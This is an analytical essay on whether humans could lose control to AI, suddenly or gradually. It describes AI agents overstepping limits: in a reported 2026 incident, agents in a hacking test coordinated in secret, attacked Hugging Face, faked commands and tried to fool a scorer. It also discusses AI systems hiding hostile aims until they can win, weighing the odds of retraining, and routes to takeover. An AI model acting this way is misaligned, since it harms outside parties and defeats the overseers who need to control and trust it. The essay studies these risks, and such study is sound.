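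If copies of an AI system did share a goal, they might give less warning than people do before changing sides. In Granovetter's model, a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 25, meaning they will riot only after 25 others have, stays quiet. If something lowers every threshold to 0, everyone riots in the same round. Human crowds usually contain a few people who act too early and get arrested. A population of identical systems might have no such early actors, although systems with identical training can still behave differently in different situations.

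### Why a system might wait

Yudkowsky argues that a single AI system could also change its behaviour suddenly. If it could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing, it would expect its operators to notice the rest and shut it down, so it would do nothing hostile. A slightly more capable system would turn hostile if it was confident of hiding everything. That improvement might take only hours, and the operators would have seen no hostile behaviour beforehand. He expects even weaker systems to avoid whatever their operators would recognise as bad, and the operators to take this as a sign that training has worked.

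For an AI system to change sides suddenly, it must have aims that last beyond its current task, be able to estimate its chances of success, and expect to be around later. Suppose an attempt now has a 50 percent chance of success and an attempt in a year would have a 90 percent chance. Waiting is better only if the chance that the developer retires or retrains the system in the meantime is below about 44 percent. Companies replace their models often, as *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed* points out, so a system that cared only about what it could do itself might do better to act early. A system that expected its successors to have the same aims could wait.

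Tests may not distinguish a safe system from one that is waiting for a chance to act on hostile aims. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system is hostile. If a test would expose a hostile system 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the developer's estimate to 9 percent. If a hostile system usually recognises tests, and they expose it only 10 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 47 percent.

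In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. They cautioned that the model had become more likely to notice that it was being tested, which might explain some of the drop. The test scenarios were artificial, and covert actions in them don't show that o3 had a long-term plan.

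### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on whether AI systems coordinate comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

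Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat. They divided the work. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. Others needed persuading, and recruiters pressed them to keep their promises. METR did not notice any agents pursuing only their own tasks and leaving the common work to others.

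About 20 percent of the agents using the message board were taking part in the attack when one agent showed, early on 11 July, that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. Within hours the share was above 90 percent. This looks like a threshold cascade, and at least one agent's recorded reasoning fits this: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

But the discovery could have drawn in most of the agents even if none of them had cared what the others were doing. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in information about how the test was scored. Only 21 gave helping their peers or the group as a reason, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. Many of them may therefore have reacted to the same news in the same way. Either process would produce a sudden change. In both, the agents learned of the discovery on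 the message board, so keeping them apart would probably have prevented the rush.

The message board also helped restrain an agent on one occasion. An agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. One agent refused to join the attack because it judged the activity malicious. However, METR found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered doing so.

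The agents misjudged their situation. They worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

### What it leaves open about long-term aims

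Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that hide their intentions from people until they can win. These agents did try to hide things, and METR found faked commands in about 7 percent of their records. But they were hiding things from the automated scorer and security checks, and they very rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. METR used AI systems to search the records and cautions that it may have missed subtler deception.

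METR also did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. There are less alarming explanations for the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Their shared goal was to pass a test, and METR's findings don't show that this goal would have lasted beyond the test.

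Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is nevertheless alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, which typically involved one agent editing a file. She fears that a future group of agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, and gradually gain control of the company's work. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. Her forecast concerns both capability and motive, but the July incident is much better evidence of the agents' capability than of any motive to take over. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler description, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found communication and concealment useful.

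### Would earlier attempts serve as warnings?

The agents' mistakes are one reason to expect warnings. A system that misjudges its odds will sometimes act too early and get caught. If AI systems, like Capozza's plotters, acted as soon as the odds justified the risk, many of their attempts would fail. Systems from different developers also differ, so some would probably act before others. The July agents made no great effort to avoid human attention, left tens of thousands of messages behind, and set off several investigations. Developers now know that agents meant to be isolated may find one another, and can test for it.

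The opposing argument is that the systems that get caught are a biased sample. Because only reckless systems reveal themselves, people could conclude from a run of clumsy failures that every hostile system is clumsy. Fixing the failures could make this worse if training removes only the behaviour that developers can see. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden more if they had focused on human investigators, and she doubts there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

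People also have to respond to the warnings they get. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, nearly all of the would-be warnings in the nine months before the Hugging Face attack were ignored. Its first example is Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations. That was people misusing AI, so it is little evidence of whether AI systems would act on their own. According to an account relayed in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on a visit to Congress after the attack that he was open to mandatory testing before release, but few of their questions were about the attack. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is more hopeful and suggests that the attack could jolt politicians into taking the danger seriously.

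Warnings from badly calibrated or short-sighted systems seem likely, since the July agents have already given one. They are much less likely from a system that plans over years and judges its chances well. Yudkowsky worries about this kind of system, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

Eastern Europe had warnings too. Soviet forces put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and Warsaw Pact troops ended the Prague Spring in 1968. Each time, the government learned that many of its citizens opposed it, and people saw that open opposition could be met with force. After 1953, East Germany went 36 years without another mass uprising, and in early 1989 most observers still took the lack of unrest as a sign of stability.

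## Do these thresholds apply to human control over AI?

Armies, cement firms, voters and crowds can all reach a point where a small change decides who wins, but each does so only under certain conditions. Five questions help show whether a small advantage could also decide a struggle in which some of the most capable AI systems are misaligned and work against the people who run them.

### Would one contest settle the matter?

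*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) describes three ways AI systems could gain military power over people. They could seize armies' weapons, make their own, or get leaders to order their forces to stand down. Steckler, who has commanded a company in the US military, thinks success would require many unlikely events to happen together. The United States alone has about 750 bases abroad and over two million troops, and other countries would still have their armies if the US military failed.

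To keep control, people have to defeat every attempt by AI systems to take it. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. After 35 independent attempts, there is about an even chance that one has succeeded. But if people learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chances, the total risk never rises above about 4 percent. The real risk would depend on how much people learn and how much more capable the AI systems become between attempts.

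The struggle for control of an AI company could matter more than any other, because AI systems that secretly controlled the company could influence how it trains later models, improving their odds in every later contest. A formula for a single battle might describe this struggle quite well, since it would take place inside one organisation. Outside the company, attackers would have to win in many places at once, so a small edge in strength would matter less and coordination would matter more.

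### Would AI systems be on one side?

Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could overpower everyone rests mostly on how many copies of an AI system could run. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that around 2036 a developer builds an AI system that can do roughly anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and their number might soon reach billions.

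The copies would not need to be smarter than people for any of this. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. He assumes that the copies all want to overthrow humanity and work together, because his essay is about whether they could succeed.

Suppose they don't all turn. Let H be the strength of people, A the strength of all AI systems, and q the share of AI systems that turn hostile. If strengths simply add up and the loyal systems fight alongside people, the hostile side is stronger when

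qA > H + (1 − q)A, or q > ½ × (1 + H/A)

If AI systems are as strong as people in total, all of them must turn against people for a takeover to succeed. If they are three times as strong, two-thirds must turn, and at ten times, 55 percent. A takeover therefore gets easier as AI numbers grow, but the hostile systems always need to be stronger than the loyal ones. The risk depends mainly on whether most AI systems would change sides together.

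Karnofsky responds to the objection that no company or government could dominate because many of them will have AI. He argues that a balance of power between owners gives no protection if the AI systems would rather cooperate with one another than with their owners. In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra similarly argues that developers will probably train the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries in broadly similar ways. If both sets of systems were badly misaligned, she writes, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

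To form such an alliance, AI systems from rival companies would each need to know that the others were sincere, and any way of checking might also help their overseers. If AI systems recruited one another by email, for example, an investigator could pose as a recruit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but nearly all of them ran on one company's research model, so they are weak evidence about systems from rival developers. Conflict and coordination could both produce a sudden shift if AI systems would act as one side, but otherwise people would have strong AI allies.

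### What could people hold in reserve?

A hostile AI would still run on computers in buildings that people own. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that in most scenarios the AI stops if somebody cuts the power, disables the cooling or disconnects the network.

Most military equipment is even harder for software to reach. Steckler was responsible for attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms worth about $400 million. He says that AI agents in total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of it, because people operate it and generally keep it off the internet. Even today's AI-enabled drones need somebody to switch them on or launch them from a catapult. With reserves like these, people would not lose control just because AI systems had become slightly better at hacking than people were at defending.

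Karnofsky doubts that being able to shut AI systems down would protect people. He suggests that the systems could use threats or promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers for them. They could also falsify a company's records to show them working on its products while they used its data centre for their own plans. They would then need only a modest amount of property that was safe from shutdown. He calls the details speculative.

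Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its AI systems will cause a disaster that does 100 units of harm. It should be willing to switch them off if doing so would cause less than 5 units of harm. When the systems only draft letters, switching them off might cause 1 unit. After they have taken over payments, hospital records and the electricity grid, it might cause 8. Once the harm from switching them off passes 5 units, the government is no longer willing to do it, although the chance of disaster is still 5 percent.

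This is a version of the lock-in that happens in markets, where each new customer makes it harder to go back. A government could limit this difficulty by maintaining manual systems and practising with them, but it would have to pay for them every year while hoping never to need them. Small shifts in strength matter less, in both conflict and bargaining, while people can use their reserves without too much harm. Markets make those reserves harder to use, so small shifts matter more.

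### Could an AI know its odds?

Thresholds are sharpest when everyone knows where they are. An AI system planning to take control would have to predict how soldiers, engineers and politicians would react to something that has never happened. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) contrasts the physical world with chess, where we can be sure that a much stronger player will win even if we don't know how. Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board.

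*A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that many classic arguments about AI risk assume AI systems could take over the world very easily, by many different routes. If success is uncertain, an AI system has much more to weigh before it tries.

Suppose an AI system would attack only if it thought its chance of success was above 60 percent, and its true chance is 30 percent. If the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, it has about a 7 percent chance of attacking by mistake. Among 1,000 such systems making independent errors, about 67 would attack too early, and people would have plenty of warning. If the standard deviation fell to 10 points, only one or two would. If all 1,000 were copies that made the same error, with a standard deviation of 20 points, there would be about a 7 percent chance that they all attacked at once, and otherwise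 none would.

Uncertainty therefore makes the thresholds in bargaining and coordination less sharp when the systems differ, but does little when they are identical. An AI system could judge its odds better in a cyberattack than in a war, because it could practise on a copy of the software. Still, the agents in the Hugging Face incident misjudged the test they were trying to cheat, even though it was entirely digital.

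### Would people grow stronger too?

People also use AI, so their defences may strengthen as the threat grows. Cotra thinks they will have to use it, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws as fast as other people's AI finds them. She expects that auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and that armies will eventually need it to resist other armies' AI.

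If both sides improve at the same rate, no threshold gets closer as long as people's own AI systems remain loyal. Suppose two countries each have a total strength of 100 and face hostile AI systems with a strength of 60. People supply 10 of the 100 in the first country and 90 in the second, and loyal AI systems supply the rest.

In the first country, the two sides are equal if 20 of the 90 change sides, which is less than a quarter of its AI systems. The second country is still ahead, by 90 to 70, even if all of its AI systems change sides. Now suppose that AI doubles in strength everywhere while people's strength stays the same. The first country is then ahead by 190 to 120, but the second loses by 110 to 120, even though all its AI systems are loyal. A country that avoids AI may be too weak, while one that depends on AI has to be able to trust it.

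Cotra expects every military to become wholly dependent on AI eventually. She adds that the danger doesn't require misaligned AI. If governments came to rely on one leading company for protection, and that company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the chief executive would in effect control the army.

The table shows how each answer affects the case for a sudden shift in control through the four mechanisms. A dash means the answer makes little difference.

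| Question | Answer for now | Conflict | Markets | Bargaining | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would one contest settle it? | No, except perhaps inside an AI company | Weaker | – | – | Stronger |
| Would AI systems be on one side? | Unknown, but likelier for copies of one model | Stronger if so | – | – | Stronger if so |
| Do people have reserves? | Yes, but using them may become too costly | Weaker | Stronger | Weaker | – |
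| Could an AI know its odds? | Poorly, especially in the physical world | – | – | Weaker | Weaker, unless the systems are identical |
| Would people grow stronger too? | Yes, while their own AI stays loyal | Weaker | Stronger | – | Stronger |

### How long would AI systems need people?

An AI system that expected to win a conflict with people might still have a reason not to fight. It would need electricity, chips, cooling and somebody to repair the equipment, and the Live Science article argues that a truly intelligent AI would see that destroying its own support system was self-defeating. This dependence could give people bargaining power, like that of the last worker a firm cannot replace.

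However, a ruler can need people without obeying them. Around 1900, Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India with about 1,000 senior civil servants, while depending on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. This dependence gave Britain a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to let them govern themselves. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who thinks human extinction is probably 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five.

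This dependence would end with what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines this as AI systems with the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their numbers without human labour. They would carry on even if a plague killed everyone. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers such systems plausible within five to ten years.

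She had described the steps in an interview recorded a few months earlier, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*. She expects AI to surpass the best human experts at any computer task in the early 2030s. AI systems could then use human workers to build robots, and within another one or two years the robots could print chips, do repairs and gather raw materials. These are one person's forecasts, and no AI system today is close to running a mine or a chip plant by itself.

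According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI system's dependence on humans protects them when that dependence and the AI's losses from a conflict add up to more than the share of resources that humans need. Suppose people need 10 percent of all resources, and the AI would lose 4 percent in a conflict and another 30 percent without human labour. People are safe until the 30 percent figure falls below 6 percent. If it fell by three percentage points a year, they could watch it fall for eight years before reaching that threshold.

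Under weak-link models of automation, an AI system's dependence on people might not fall steadily. If the system could do everything needed to run its power stations except replace one kind of valve, it would still lose its electricity without people. Its dependence could stay at 30 percent for eight years and then drop to zero in the month a robot learned to replace the valve. Until then, people's bargaining position would look strong, and the AI would have a good reason to stay friendly because it could see the change coming.

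An AI system might be able to stop cooperating with people before it can do every task it relies on them for, because some of its needs are less urgent than others. A power station would stop within days if nobody delivered fuel or made repairs, but chips can run for years. If 5 percent of the chips in use failed every year, about half would still work after 13 years. An AI system that could run the power stations but not make chips could stop cooperating with people and spend the next decade learning to make chips.

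*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that an AI system that no longer needed humans would still have a reason for conflict if it wanted resources they have. This is its reply to people who argue that the AI could leave humans alone. People might still be protected if AI made the economy so large that they needed only a tiny share of it. In the example, if people needed 3 percent of resources, the 4 percent loss from a conflict would be enough to protect them even after the AI had stopped needing their labour. But people need land, food and energy, and a richer AI economy could outbid them for all three.

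In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI's dependence on human help favours well-behaved systems only if people repair and support them in preference to others. As AI systems multiply, each one gets less human help, and that help has less influence on which systems thrive. If the systems could largely maintain themselves, their population could keep growing while the human population shrank. So people have the most influence over which AI systems spread while the systems still need them, provided people can tell which ones behave well.

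### Could an AI build its own industry unnoticed?

Software can spread around the world in minutes, but a robot economy requires mines, ships, power lines and factories. Suppose AI systems had 10,000 robots that could do the work of skilled tradespeople, and needed 10 million to run everything they depended on. The robots would have to double their number about ten times, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. Either way, people could see the factories in satellite images and the cargo at customs.

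*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers an AI that has secretly taken over one country and governs it through human puppets. The AI would probably need humanoid robots, mainly to operate machinery designed for people. The country would be most vulnerable to outside attack while the AI was building its robot industry, so the AI would try to build it quickly and, at first, in secret. Kaveh thinks such projects would be limited by how fast anyone can move material around the world. He also argues that it would be impossible to prepare a worldwide attack undetected.

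If other countries noticed, the build-up would resemble the rise of a rival power, and they would have a reason to attack while they could still win. An AI system that understood this might decide not to try. In this case, gradual physical growth helps people because it gives them time to act.

But an AI system may need to hide only its intentions. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Companies would order the robots, governments would approve the factories, and newspapers would report the growth as good news. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kaveh criticises, governments help build the robot economy that later replaces them. Every step would be visible, but no single step would give people an obvious reason to stop.

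AI's progress towards self-sufficiency may therefore be easier to measure than its intentions. Governments could count how many essential jobs in electricity, mining and chipmaking still need people, and require that people keep doing some of them. That would cost money, and a country that did it alone might fall behind.

### Many obstacles or many routes?

*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues that discussions of AI takeover are often superficial and neglect practical difficulties. Steckler agrees that these difficulties matter. He thinks a superintelligence might overcome any one of them, but that having to overcome all of them makes the worst scenarios improbable.

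Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides one such scenario into six conditions. A superintelligent system must exist. If it doesn't already know enough to cause a catastrophe, it must quickly learn the rest. It must then quickly gain control of something that could cause one, such as a weapons system. Its knowledge and control together must make it capable of the catastrophe, and it must then quickly misuse that capability. Luuk uses "quickly" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of weeks.

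If each of six conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 12 percent. Steckler's argument relies on this arithmetic, which also applies to a long task that fails if any one step fails. The arithmetic may mislead for two reasons.

First, the conditions may not be independent, since an AI system good enough to meet one would probably be better at meeting the others. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very strong, with a 95 percent chance of meeting each condition, or weaker, with a 45 percent chance. The average chance for each condition is still 70 percent, but the chance of meeting all six is now 37 percent, about three times what it would be if the conditions were independent.

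There may also be other routes to catastrophe. If three independent routes each had a 12 percent chance, the chance that at least one worked would be about 32 percent. Luuk claims that his conditions are sufficient for a rapid catastrophe, not that they are necessary, and he mentions accidents and slower routes that fall outside them. Showing that one condition will fail rules out only the scenarios that require it.

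Luuk's main target is the condition that the system learns what it needs quickly. He argues that discoveries about the physical world require experiments, and that cleverness cannot make cells grow or materials age any faster. To test this, he simulated researchers who choose which ideas to try. A researcher with intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a share r of the ideas would work, the chance of picking one that does is

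β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligence. If one idea in ten would work, the superintelligence succeeds with 91 percent of its choices and the ordinary researcher with 19 percent, so the superintelligence is about 4.8 times as fast. As working ideas become rarer, its speed approaches but never exceeds 9 times the ordinary researcher's. When each test took 100 times as long, as Luuk assumed for physical experiments, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed about 96 times as long to finish.

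The limit of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and Luuk chose both numbers. If ordinary researchers scored 0.01, the limit would be 90. The simulated researcher also tries one idea at a time, whereas Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could try many at once. Luuk replies that later discoveries depend on earlier ones, so extra researchers can help only so much. Both points are reasonable, but the simulation cannot show which matters more, because Luuk designed it to illustrate his argument without using data about real research.

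He also makes an exception for purely digital attacks, where an AI system can run thousands of experiments in a day. Evidence of rapid progress is strongest there, since AI systems have already gone from failing simulated network attacks to completing them reliably. He therefore recommends putting slow physical steps in front of dangerous actions, such as turning a key or getting approval from two people. In his simulation of digital research, adding compulsory delays like these cut the superintelligence's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He accepts that companies have commercial reasons to remove such steps. Their caution could decline gradually, but the risk would rise suddenly if the last compulsory approval disappeared.

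### What the disagreement is about

Steckler and Cotra differ most over how much armies will rely on AI. Steckler thinks the US military is too large, too cautious and too bureaucratic to hand control to AI soon. Some of its cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made them obsolete, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He also thinks people would be learning more about the dangers of AI during any such change.

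Most of the examples come from peacetime, when being slow does an army little harm. Ukraine's army used few small attack drones in early 2022 and more than a million in 2024, although people still piloted most of them. The American military already uses AI in planning. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, which is responsible for operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, expects governments to abandon their promises to keep a human in the loop, because those that kept them would lose to rivals that did not.

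None of this contradicts what Steckler says about present equipment, since Claude can advise a commander without being able to fly a helicopter. Whether bad advice could do as much damage as direct control depends on how often commanders check the advice. An AI system that chose which threats a general heard about might keep an army from fighting without disabling any of its weapons. That would be Steckler's third route, where his points about crews and internet connections matter least.

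Ajeya Cotra describes a stage when people would be worse than useless in any physical contest and every country would rely on an entirely automated military. She says AI systems could then trivially take over the world if they wanted to, but that this stage comes well after AI first becomes self-sufficient. She and Steckler agree about roughly what a takeover by force would require, but disagree about how soon those conditions could arrive.

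Disagreements like this seem to be typical. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular technology podcast. The guests' disagreements about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts or values. Two of the guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agreed about what AI could do at the time but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Guests on one podcast are a small and unusual sample, but most arguments about thresholds fit the same description.

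Researchers could answer some of the open questions by measuring how much military equipment works without a crew, how long an electricity grid runs without AI, whether AI systems from different companies cooperate against their instructions, and how long a robot takes to learn a repair. The answers would change with the technology, so researchers would have to keep measuring.

Other disagreements are about how to model the problem, and measuring present systems will not settle them. Karnofsky counts AI systems as one population, whereas his critics expect them to be divided among their owners. Steckler treats the obstacles as separate, while those who worry more expect one capable system to overcome many of them together. Luuk treats experiments as the limit on progress, but others think existing knowledge may already be enough for a catastrophe.

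Armies could at least test how much they depend on AI. A military that held a yearly exercise with all its AI systems switched off would learn how many of its units could still fight and whether that number was falling.

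## Could control be lost gradually, with no threshold at all?

An army that never practised without AI would slowly lose the ability to fight without it. Some researchers expect people to lose control of far more than armies in this way, with no battle or coup and no clear date when it happened.

### Getting what can be measured

Half of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a gradual loss of control. It starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can test a thousand messages to find out which one persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to find out whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse because it can try so many more strategies.

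Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report 60 percent of them. The police could cut the number of reports from 6,000 to 5,400 by preventing 1,000 crimes, or by making the reporting form so tedious that only 54 percent of victims finish it. An AI system that kept whichever method lowered the number with the fewest resources would probably choose the tedious form. Christiano similarly imagines companies raising their profits by manipulating customers, and investors owning more and more on paper while their advisers deceive them into thinking that their money has an effect.

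People can improve a bad measure, for example by surveying households about crimes they never reported, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But as the strategies become more complicated, finding the flaws in a measure becomes too hard for people, so they hand that job to AI systems, which also pursue something measurable. A country that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people would be getting richer, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong.

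*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this future is likely enough to worry about, though it does not claim that its objections are decisive. Christiano's whole scenario depends on how soon people would lose the ability to repair their measures, and his essay offers no evidence about that.

### Systems that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems need people to function. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but most of their influence comes from being needed. AI could remove that need even if its capabilities never jumped and no AI system tried to seize power.

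In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Companies supply coffee because people have wages to spend on it. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Any company that insisted on human decisions would lose out to competitors that didn't. This could happen faster if people expected automation, since few people would want to spend years learning a skill that AI is about to replace.

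Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. A movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful it could become. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

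Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators rely on soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would be in a similar position.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people's income grows by 5 percent a year while the whole economy, including whatever AI systems do for their own purposes, grows by 20 percent. After 20 years people earn more than two and a half times as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100 percent to 7 percent. The share falls by an eighth of its value every year, and the trend does not change when it drops below one half in the sixth year.

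### How losses could feed one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which the state might correct the economy, or public opinion might correct the state, can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would starve, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

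The calculation that described a nuclear pile can also describe a gradual loss of influence. Suppose every point of influence that people lose in one area leads them to lose k more points elsewhere over the next four years, and so on. At k = 0.9, an initial loss of one point grows until it levels off at ten. At k = 1.1, the losses continue until people have almost no influence left, which takes about a century. After 20 years, people would have lost about 4.7 points at k = 0.9 and 7.7 at k = 1.1, and few could tell which path they were on. So even a slow decline can have a threshold, in this case k = 1, above which the losses keep themselves going.

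In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without anyone organising against it. In the example, if people won back 0.2 points for every point they lost, k would fall from 1.1 to 0.9 and the decline would stop. Jedlička gives historical reasons to expect resistance, but he does not estimate its strength either.

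He also points out that people act on what they expect. For example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people came to believe that AI was about to take away their influence, they might start a serious conflict over it well before that happened, which could make an otherwise gradual change abrupt. Jedlička calls such a rupture a social singularity.

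### Ownership, votes and changing course

An August 2025 essay, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that people would keep control of the economy because they own the capital and, by default, would still own it after their wages disappeared. They could tell their AI systems to invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies could push those wages down to little more than the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left.

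But most people own very little capital. The essay accepts this and concludes that extreme concentration of power among a few people is more likely. Its guess is that a world where developers solve alignment (making AI do what its users want) but everybody still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For somebody with no shares and no wage, it might not matter much whether everybody loses power or a few people keep it.

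Citizens with votes could insist on a share of the income. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise on, draft and enforce laws. According to the essay, this would do little harm if the AI systems were well aligned, since they might govern better than people do. The essay also suggests giving every citizen an AI system to represent their political interests. Votes might then count for more than they do now, if governments still had to respect them.

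According to the essay, it is especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI systems whether their policies would remove them from power, and they meet often enough to make deals and keep them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi disagrees and treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people will voluntarily hand over more and more power.

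Their disagreement depends partly on how well aligned the AI is. Owners whose AI systems mislead them about their investments have the wealth on paper that Christiano described. If the systems are actively hostile, the danger is an ordinary takeover. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive between those cases, when the systems are always slightly unreliable but have no plan to seize power. The essay doubts that this middle state would last, because companies would put millions of fast AI systems to work on alignment, and those systems would either largely solve it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

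It also tries to make the best case for the opposite view. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and whoever gives AI the most freedom gets ahead. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and come to think it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own goals. Those who refuse keep control of their own property, but it becomes a shrinking share of the economy. This case turned out to be more convincing than expected, according to the essay, though still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

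Finally, gradual harm leaves people time to study the problem and change course once it becomes obvious, but changing course may become harder in the meantime. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, which makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now. He expects most ways of making them reliable to involve reorganising human work around them, and he worries about that more than about a rebellion. An office that had reorganised in this way would have to do more than cancel its AI subscription to go back.

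### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event brings it down. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. No single harm would end civilisation, but each makes it harder to cope with the others.

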